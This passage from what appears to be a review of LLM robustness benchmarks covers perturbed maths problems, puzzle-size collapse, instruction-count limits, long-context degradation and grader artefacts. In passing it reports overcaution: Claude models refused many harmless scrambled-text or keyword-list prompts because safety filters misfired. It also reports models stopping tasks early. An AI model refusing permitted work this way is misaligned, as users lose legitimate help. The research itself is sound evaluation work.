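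phi4-mini's results contain one more oddity. Its figure for padding is 0.776, and its baseline is 0.723, so it seems to do better when the problem contains unneeded text. But the first figure is Stability, which gives most weight to the longest prompts, and the second is ordinary accuracy. The problems also count differently. Each one has equal weight in the baseline, whereas a problem that yielded many valid padded versions counts more in the 0.776 than one that yielded few. Padding may really have helped phi4-mini, but showing this would require comparing ordinary accuracy on the same problems with and without it.

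### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Golsefid's 100 problems come from *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier and much more famous experiment by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple. They turned each problem into a template and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of it. After testing 25 models, they concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot genuinely reason.

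GSM-Symbolic also varies the number of clauses in a problem. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and a second takes 25 percent off any bill over $10. These clauses change the answer, first to $24 and then to $18. Another version of the test, called NoOp, instead adds a single distractor, which doesn't affect the answer.

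| Accuracy (%) | One clause removed | Same clauses | One added | Two added | One distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In the best-known distractor problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

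Critics first challenged a different result, that most models did worse when only the names and numbers changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that scores on sets of 100 questions vary a lot by chance. For a model with 80 percent accuracy, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, and one did significantly better.

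Two of those four differences may come from a copying error in the original paper. In its results table, Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version both score 74.6 percent on the new problems, although they are 13 points apart on the old ones. The two versions of Gemma-7b also have identical scores on the new problems, despite a 17-point gap on the old ones.

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new versions can have harder sums. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template only allows totals from 100 to 500. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers are larger across the dataset. They reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others, and found a significant change in eight. In four of the eight, the change was no longer significant once they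 accounted for the size of the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so it is wrong to model its answers as coin flips. They conceded that the drop is not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

The critics haven't ruled out a real drop. With only 100 original problems per model, a real drop of five points usually wouldn't be statistically significant, and Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a decline when they compared the models as a group. But a small drop, partly due to bigger numbers in the problems, is poor evidence that language models cannot reason.

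As clauses are added to the problems, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy falls by 6 percent, then 14 percent, then 39 percent. Ivanova and colleagues argue that each clause adds arithmetic, so errors compound even if the reasoning is perfect. However, compounding at a constant error rate would cut accuracy by about the same proportion each time. Perhaps the later clauses are harder or add more than one step, which Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge can happen. o1-preview's accuracy barely changed as clauses were added, so this weakness was already disappearing in 2024.

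The statistical objections don't undermine the distractor result, since all 25 models did significantly worse. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. Apple had not released its distractor problems, so the experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each distractor was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On these, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

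Some of the rejected distractors were clearly bad. One added that reviewers had later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That plausibly changes the points total, so it is reasonable for a model to adjust its answer.

But the audit may understate how much distractors hurt accuracy. The auditors are language models too, so they may label the most misleading distractors ambiguous and discard them. The two auditors also differed widely, with one keeping 12 percent of the distractors and the other 36 percent, though accuracy didn't fall significantly on either set. Human labels would be a better check. Golsefid's results for o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash also suggest that newer models are mostly unaffected by distractors on these problems, although language models vetted those distractors too.

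### Harder problems

Grade-school problems are now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple variant of each problem, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which needs a different and more difficult method. They changed as little text as possible while making sure that the answer changed. A problem and its variant are therefore close to a minimal pair, two prompts that differ by one small edit which changes the correct answer.

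OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94 percent of the originals, 95 percent of the simple variants and 78 percent of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 67, 62 and 39 percent. All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. The hard variants change only slightly more of the original text than the simple ones do, so a measure like Golsefid's, which counts changed characters, would give both kinds of variant nearly the same score.

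Much of the drop reflects harder mathematics. To find out how much came from memorised methods that no longer applied, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from o1-mini and 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this cause. In one example, the original problem is to find the chance that three presenters sit in consecutive seats when ten people sit around a table, which is 1/12. The hard variant fixes the order of the presenters and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer is then 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

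MATH-Perturb also shows how memorisation can inflate a baseline. An older model, MetaMath-13B, solved 32 percent of the original problems that came from MATH's public training set but only 5 percent of those from its test set. It solved 7 percent of simple variants of the training problems. A Collapse Point measured against the 32 percent baseline would make the model look fragile, though it probably could never solve most of these problems without having seen them.

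In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions without changing the mathematics. They applied 13 transformations, such as reversing the words, interleaving two problems or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo all but the simplest transformation. A person with pen and paper could recover the exact problem.

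Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 percent for Qwen3-30B and 53 percent for Nemotron-7B, two models with freely downloadable weights. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack. The benchmark counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures, but a developer would fix them in very different ways.

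The large drops in the open models may come from difficulty decoding the text rather than from worse mathematical reasoning. Some transformations break words into single characters, which is awkward for a system that reads tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65 percent when it ran up and down in columns. The models also had a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, and Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. Decoding uses up tokens, so some models may have run out before they finished the mathematics.

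In a second experiment from the same paper, Golikov and colleagues left the problems unscrambled, so the models had nothing to decode. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and graded only the last. The open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on it as the number of earlier problems grew. In the models whose attention the team measured, the middle and late layers still put 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention on the earlier problems while working on the last one. This fits the dilution account, though it doesn't prove that the attention to earlier problems caused the errors.

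### Tests from the second half of 2026

Golsefid's four models were already old when the study appeared, so its results are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026), Lyu, Ma and colleagues tested eight models from four families. They split 620 science and mathematics problems into conversations of 3 to 13 turns and introduced one of 13 kinds of fault, such as an incorrect premise, conflicting evidence or a misleading hint about the method. They ran each problem with and without the fault.

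Models with higher accuracy on the clean problems sometimes lost more when a fault appeared, partly because a model that solves few problems has few correct answers to lose. A high score on clean problems therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on faulty ones. Errors often stayed hidden for several turns, and once an error had spread beyond the turn where it began, it was more likely to persist than to disappear. Faults in the reasoning reduced final accuracy the most, and a test that only added typos or padding would have missed this effect.

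Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, ran a cleaner test with graded difficulty on 16 open models in November. Their prompts contain rules such as "if A then B" with meaningless names, and the model must classify the last link in the chain as true, false or indeterminate. They doubled the number of links from 1 to 128 and, in a second phase, doubled the number of irrelevant rules in the same way. Most models stayed nearly perfect on the long chains, and only some did poorly with many irrelevant rules. In a third phase, one statement contradicted the chain, which made "indeterminate" the correct answer. Ordinary instruction-tuned models scored essentially zero, while reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

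This resembles Golsefid's finding that models work through impossible premises instead of flagging them. But the correct answer was "true" in every prompt of the first two phases and in none of the third. A model that always answered "true" would score perfectly on the first two and zero on the last, and the instruction-tuned models came close to this pattern. The prompt also gave no instruction to label contradictory rules "indeterminate", as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. Adding long chains with a false or indeterminate conclusion would show whether the models were following the links.

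Experts can still find edits that greatly reduce a model's accuracy without changing the problem's answer. In an example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), such edits to one olympiad problem cut the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 70 to 20 percent. The edits exploited mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. This is a single example that the organisers chose to publish, so it doesn't show how common such edits are.

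### What lies below level 0

A graded design separates causes well. If Golsefid had tested only one level of one family of perturbations, gpt-4o-mini might have looked almost as good as gemini-2.5-flash if that family was paraphrase, or far worse if it was distractors. Testing several levels also shows whether a model declines gradually or fails at the first added sentence.

These results reveal little about prompts that contain less than the seed, because Golsefid's curves start at level 0 with complete problems. A few of the experiments remove something, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

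GSM-Symbolic includes versions of its problems with one clause removed. These are shorter but still complete, with a definite answer, so they test whether less work makes a problem easier. Removing the clause made no clear difference for GPT-4o and o1-preview. Some of the faults that Lyu and colleagues introduce delete a condition the problem needs, but the original answer is still the reference, so a model that asks for the missing condition may get no credit.

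Golsefid's questions with missing information come closest to short questions that leave something out. The models flagged more than nine in ten of them, but the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and instructions for handling it. People who leave something out of a short question rarely add such a warning.

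## Experiments that enlarge the task: more steps, more instructions, more text

Most of Golsefid's perturbations alter a problem without making it much bigger. Other researchers enlarge the task until the model fails, by adding steps to the solution, instructions to the prompt or text around the question. All three methods have produced steep declines in performance, but part of each decline probably came from the test rather than the model.

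### More steps: puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, disks are stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The rules are the same at every size, so adding disks makes the solution longer without adding anything new to understand.

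In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested language models on this puzzle and three others. Mirzadeh also led GSM-Symbolic. The team chose puzzles partly because models may have seen the answers to popular maths tests. One possible sign of this is that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

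The team mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer directly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the team analysed 25 samples at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, though they had plenty left.

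On easy puzzles, Claude's reasoning often contained the right solution early, followed by several wrong ones. One comparison somewhat favours the models that don't reason, because it gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and counted a success if any attempt worked, so models with short answers got more attempts. But the models that don't reason also did as well or better on plain accuracy.

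The collapse doesn't fit the simplest pⁿ model, in which every move carries the same risk of error. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40. A constant risk that high would cause an error in about half of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. The models' accuracy per move must have fallen, either because the puzzle was larger or because the solution was getting longer. Putting a complete algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have trouble carrying out a procedure, not just finding one.

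### The dispute over the collapse

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month. Lawsen wrote it largely with the help of Claude Opus, and The Decoder describes it as a joke paper that went viral, but its main objection was serious. In the River Crossing test, Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing for not solving puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, even though those puzzles have no solution.

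Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, and a list for 13 disks takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. This can explain failures only on the largest puzzles. Most models collapsed before nine disks, when the list would have taken a few thousand tokens. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

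In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They stood by their conclusion because the models had mostly failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with normal sampling.

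Lawsen's last argument was that models do well if they can answer in a different form. When asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, several models almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This program is a textbook exercise, however, so a model can write it from memory. A correct program is enough for someone who can run it, but it doesn't show that the model can reliably carry out hundreds of moves itself.

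Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks even though no single reply had to be long, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. This set-up has a problem too, because each request starts the model mid-game and one bad reply still fails the whole puzzle. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, starting to struggle at four disks and often making legal moves that only shifted the same disks back and forth.

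The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In the bigger puzzle, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. Every actor is then always with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken, and the model only has to repeat the same trip until it has made 197 crossings. With three seats, it has to search for a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which fits Arbuzov and colleagues' proposal that most of the risk lies in a few key decisions.

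The collapse on impossible puzzles was an artefact, but the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that Shojaee and colleagues favoured a grand explanation over mundane ones. That seems fair, since a model that loses track after 40 moves may still be able to reason. The finding about easy puzzles has held up best, because neither output limits nor impossible puzzles could have affected it.

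All of these tests used models from 2025, so they don't establish eight disks as a limit for current models. The chain test by Islam and colleagues is more recent, but all its long chains had the same correct answer, so it can't show how much newer models have improved.

### More instructions: from ten keywords to thousands

A model can fail to follow a long list of instructions even when each one is trivial. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included a list of exact words. The list grew from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each step, and a script searched the report for each word. When the list had 500 words, even the best model included 68 percent of them.

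Accuracy declined in three patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect until the list reached 150 words or more, then dropped. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of their accuracy early and levelled off at 7 to 15 percent. At around 150 to 200 words, models missed words late in the list more often than early ones, but this bias faded on longer lists as they failed more overall. They mostly left words out rather than using the wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

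These shapes depend on where the test stops, because a model that looks perfect up to 500 words may still fail at 2,000. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, extended the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models gave much the same curves as before, but the new ones did so well at 500 words that Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000.

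| Model | Result on the extended test |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Missed about half by 5,000, and often refused to answer at all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often produced little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99 percent up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

The headline is too broad, because Arize's test shows only that models have become much better at including listed words, which is an unusually easy kind of instruction. The score is also an average share of words included, so a report with 5,000 required words can score 99 percent and still lack about 50 of them.

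Models do much worse when the instructions are more varied. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 types of rule, such as avoiding a letter, writing a set number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. Each prompt had between 1 and 12 rules, and scripts checked whether the replies followed each one. Vasileva defines a model's breaking point as the smallest number of rules at which fewer than half of its replies follow all of them. The breaking point was seven rules for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

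Most of these failures come from small error rates multiplying. On average, each added rule lowered the pass rate per rule to 92.2 percent of its previous level:

pass rate per rule = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

When given eight rules, models followed each one about 41 percent of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. If every model had the same independent 41 percent chance of following each rule, it would follow all eight less than 0.1 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the average combines strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. Vasileva found that within a single model, failures on different rules were nearly independent. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature. For example, one wrong sentence count breaks every rule about the number of sentences.

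Accuracy depended heavily on the type of rule. Models included mandatory words 98 percent of the time when that was the only rule, and 80 percent across the whole test. For the number of paragraphs, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 40 percent. A model can include a word and move on, but it has to keep track of a paragraph count until the end. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Arize's thousands of instructions and Vasileva's six or seven.

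The number of instructions is a crude measure of difficulty because some instructions are much harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed each of 15 instructions given one at a time. It always included a title, used quotation marks and avoided commas when told to. Its three worst instructions had success rates of 62, 73 and 81 percent, so it would follow all three only about 37 percent of the time if failures were independent. Instructions may also interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing conflict between instructions is an important part of the usual decline in compliance as more are added.

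Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to remove both problems by making every instruction the same kind. Each one tells the model to replace a particular word with another in a meaningless text, so no instruction is harder than the next or depends on it. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 of these instructions with 95 percent accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. This measurement is much cleaner than the others, but it covers only one fairly old model and a task with no practical use.

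Instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark drawn from real applications of AI agents, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov's review of earlier work, even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions.

### Six tasks in one prompt

Testers can also add whole tasks instead of rules. *Degradation of Multi-Task Prompting Across Six NLP Tasks and LLM Families* (Di Maio and Gozzi, 2025) tested six small open models on 500 film reviews. The first prompt contained one task, returning the review in JSON, a structured data format. Later prompts added translating the review into Italian, identifying its sentiment (positive or negative), emotion and film genre, and finally listing the people, organisations and places named.

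The effect of adding tasks varied by model and by task. Qwen3 4B was stable throughout, and all six models held steady on sentiment. Adding a sixth task cut Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on genre from 38.4 to 3.2 percent, and by then its accuracy on emotion had fallen from 31.1 to 1.5 percent. DeepSeek R1 7B's score for JSON rose from 32.0 percent with one task to 70.6 percent with six. Llama 3.1 8B's score for translation more than doubled when the prompt also asked about sentiment.

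Di Maio and Gozzi gave most models the tasks in the same order and reversed it for only two, so the effect of the number of tasks is hard to separate from the effect of their type. Gemma, for example, may have struggled with the list of names rather than with having six tasks. GPT-4.1 also wrote the reference translations, so a higher score partly reflects a closer resemblance to GPT-4.1.

The improvements are still worth taking seriously because larger models have shown them too. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did up to 12.4 percent better when two or three related tasks shared a prompt than when each had its own. DeepSeek clearly did worst on JSON when the prompt was shortest. Di Maio and Gozzi suggest that the extra tasks showed it how to structure the answer. If they had kept only the reviews it formatted correctly with the shortest prompt,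 they would have discarded two thirds of them and missed most of the effect.

### More text: the same question, further apart

In long prompts, the relevant fact is often surrounded by thousands of other sentences, so a wrong answer may only mean that the model didn't find it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate finding information from using it. They split ordinary problems into the evidence and the question, put filler between them, and asked the model in a separate run to copy both parts exactly. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent.

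The first filler was a set of essays, which might distract a model. Blank spaces also lowered accuracy, but by less. For the two open models, Llama and Mistral 7B, the team then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
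| Grade-school maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing short programs | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Attention dilution can't explain these drops, because masked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is a bias, learned in training, about where things appear in a text. The masked filler still puts 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question, and that distance alone might cause the drops.

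To test this, they put the blank spaces before the evidence, so that the question came right after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But they hadn't masked these spaces, so dilution could again have contributed. Neither experiment removed both dilution and distance, so the title's claim that length alone lowers accuracy is plausible but not quite proven.

The larger commercial models did much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and gained 6 on grade-school maths. The figures for Claude are hard to trust because its results on adding numbers and on programming are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

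A prompt of the same length lowers accuracy more when the relevant information is hard to find. Kutomanov's review describes NoLiMa, a test in which the relevant fact shares no words with the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on this test fell from 99.3 percent on short prompts to 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4o's trouble with long prompts was mostly in finding the relevant information.

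Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on grade-school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to its usual 70.6. The remedy also serves as a diagnostic test, since if a model recovers this way, it failed because of the long prompt rather than the difficulty of the question.

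Newer evidence on length mostly comes from tests that also change something else. Golsefid's padding barely affected o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, but those prompts were short. SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark covered in Kutomanov's review, gives a model one constraint and continues the conversation for 50 turns. By the end, compliance had fallen by more than 11 percent, though a language model did the grading and the requests changed from turn to turn.

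### When the test fails instead of the model

A script that checks only for a correct final answer gives a zero to a model that reasoned badly, but also to one that ran out of tokens, refused to answer or put the answer in the wrong place. These other failures become more common as tasks grow, so together they can look like a collapse in ability.

Truncating replies can greatly lower a model's rank. When Vasileva raised the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second. Truncation may also have affected DeepSeek V4 Pro, which followed 22.4 percent of individual rules and 22.4 percent of complete sets. A model that occasionally forgets a rule should score far higher on individual rules than on complete sets, so many of DeepSeek's failures were probably replies with nothing to grade. In a later experiment with a larger output limit, its breaking point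 rose from three rules to five.

Developers' interfaces usually report whether a reply hit the output limit, so a tester can count those replies separately and rerun them with a higher limit. Even a high limit may not be enough. Arize found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could use its whole output budget for reasoning. A model may also stop well short of the limit. In the test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, o3 was asked to include 500 keywords in a report but wrote only about 1,500 tokens, or some 1,100 words, which is hardly enough to fit them all in sensibly.

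Refusals should also be counted separately from other failures. In Vasileva's test, about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible prompts were refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many of Arize's lists, apparently because combinations of words like "anthrax" and "cyanide" set off a safety filter, and longer lists were more likely to contain such combinations. Arize removed the suspicious words and retried, which makes the curve a better measure of memory but a worse guide to what a user would experience.

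Larger test items are also more likely to be impossible. Vasileva's software rejected about 32 percent of randomly chosen sets of four rules, and about 98 percent of sets of twelve, because the rules contradicted one another. Without that check, nearly all of the largest prompts would have been unsolvable, and every model would have appeared to collapse on them. For puzzles, researchers can find the impossible items by running a solver on each one before the test. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids the problem by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

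Accuracy below chance is a good sign that the grader is at fault rather than the model's judgement. Gemma scored 1.5 percent on emotion, where random guessing among the five labels would get about 20 percent. Unless it had settled on one rare label, it was probably leaving the answer out or using labels that weren't on the list. Du and colleagues report a drop for Claude that would leave it at 14.6 percent on multiple-choice questions with only four options. Reading twenty of the failed replies would reveal the cause in most cases like these.

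Graders can be too lenient as well. When prompts contained ten instructions, a language model acting as judge passed 65.7 percent of replies as following them all, while a script passed only 21.3 percent, according to Kutomanov's account of the study by Harada and colleagues. Scripts can also miss failures. Vasileva found that 82.4 percent of the replies that passed a check for including code blocks contained empty ones. A tester can catch both kinds of error by running known good and bad answers through the grader at every task size. Vasileva did something similar with 444 sets of rules that no reply could satisfy, and no model passed any of them.

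### Which dial exposes which weakness

It is hard to vary the number of steps, the number of instructions and the amount of text separately. Arize's prompt with 5,000 keywords is also tens of thousands of tokens long, and a correct answer has at least 5,000 words. Kutomanov's review describes an experiment by Wang and Sun that kept the prompt length fixed and varied only how many changing values the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two values and below 5 percent with 46, so the amount of text can't have caused the drop. Increasing one kind of demand can also hurt performance on another. In a 2026 study by Mittal, also in Kutomanov's review, adding a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 93 to 27 percent.

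Researchers who varied steps, instructions and text separately found different weaknesses. Adding steps exposes models that know a procedure but can't carry it out for long. Asking for a program tests whether the model knows the procedure, and asking for a list of moves tests whether it can carry it out. Adding instructions exposes rules that a model drops or loses count of, which testers will see only if they check whether a reply satisfies all the rules at once. Adding text exposes models that can repeat a fact word for word and still fail to use it. How well a model handles one kind of added complexity is a poor guide to how well it handles the others. GPT-5.5, for example, could include thousands of keywords but failed when given seven mixed rules.

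Results at the easiest settings deserve more attention than they usually get. Reasoning models had no advantage on the easiest puzzles, and DeepSeek R1 7B performed worst with a single task. A tester who looks only for the level of complexity at which a model fails would miss both results. Even these simple prompts gave the model all the information it needed, though, since a one-disk Tower of Hanoi prompt still includes a full set of rules.

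## Automated searches for the perturbations that break a model

Golsefid's seven families and five severity levels make 35 kinds of change, and each prompt gets only one of them. A real prompt can have typos, an odd layout and a missing fact at once. Ten changes that a tester can switch on or off give 1,024 versions of a single prompt, and twenty give more than a million, which is too many to list by hand. A hand-made list also covers only the weaknesses the tester thought of. An automated search instead tries some perturbations and uses the results to decide what to try next.

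### A driving prompt with 240 settings

Chakraborty and colleagues ran such a search on language models that drive a car in a simulator, using adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation. The car is on a four-lane highway. At each step, the prompt gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the car and the five nearest to it. It specifies a cautious or a fast driving style and includes three worked examples from similar scenes. The model replies with one of five actions: move left, move right, carry on, speed up or slow down.

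The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only the prompt. Its state is the set of changes it has made so far, and it has nine possible moves.

| Type | Moves |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Ask for cautious driving; ask for fast driving |
| Deletion | Remove positions; remove speeds; remove accelerations; remove lanes; remove the worked examples |
| Noise | Add small random errors to the numbers |
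| Reordering | Shuffle the vehicles and the details about them |

Five of the nine moves delete something, so this search reaches prompts with less information than the seed. A search therefore doesn't have to be an additive test. But a deletion may change the right answer. If the prompt no longer gives the speed of the car ahead, slowing down may become the right choice when it wasn't before. The search therefore can't simply grade replies against the original answer.

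Every prompt asks for one of the two styles. The examples, the noise and the shuffling can each be on or off, and at least one of the four vehicle details must stay, so there are 2 × 2³ × 15 = 240 settings. The paper counts 17,320 orders in which the search could make the changes, but this includes orders that remove all four details. Excluding those leaves 12,232. Many orders lead to the same setting, so the search stores the replies for each setting and reuses them.

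At each new setting, the search collects five replies and measures how much they disagree. One measure, action diversity, subtracts each action's share of the replies from 1, multiplies the results and divides by 0.8⁵ so that the maximum is 1. If three replies are to speed up and two are to slow down, the score is (0.4 × 0.6)/0.328, or 0.73. The score is 0 for five identical replies and 1 for five different ones. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried Shannon entropy, which rises more gradually, and the simulator's driving reward with the sign reversed. The search's reward for each move is the change in whichever score it uses.

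### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

In one scene, the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.87 for diversity when the prompt asked for cautious driving and had no worked examples. Shuffling the details lowered the score to 0, a reward of −0.87. Then removing the lanes raised it to 0.94, a reward of +0.94. The rewards along a path always add up to the score at its end, here 0.94. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would not have taken this path, because shuffling lowered the score.

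Monte Carlo tree search can get past a bad move because it judges each move by where the paths through it lead. It treats the settings as a branching tree with the unmodified prompt at the top, and repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting at the top, it follows the most promising move at each branch. The usual rule picks the move with the highest value of average reward + c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has tried that move, and c is a constant.
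2. **Expand.** When it reaches a branch with untried moves, it tries one, sends the new prompts to the model and scores the replies.
3. **Roll out.** It makes further moves, often at random, until it reaches a depth limit.
4. **Back up.** It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every move on the path.

The square-root term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one move has an average reward of 0.5 after 16 tries and another has 0.3 after 4. With c = 1, their values are 0.93 and 1.17, so the search tries the second one next. The second move's square-root term shrinks as the search keeps trying it, and if its rewards stay low, the search goes back to the first. Chakraborty and colleagues used a variant that gradually adds new moves at a branch as the search visits it more often.

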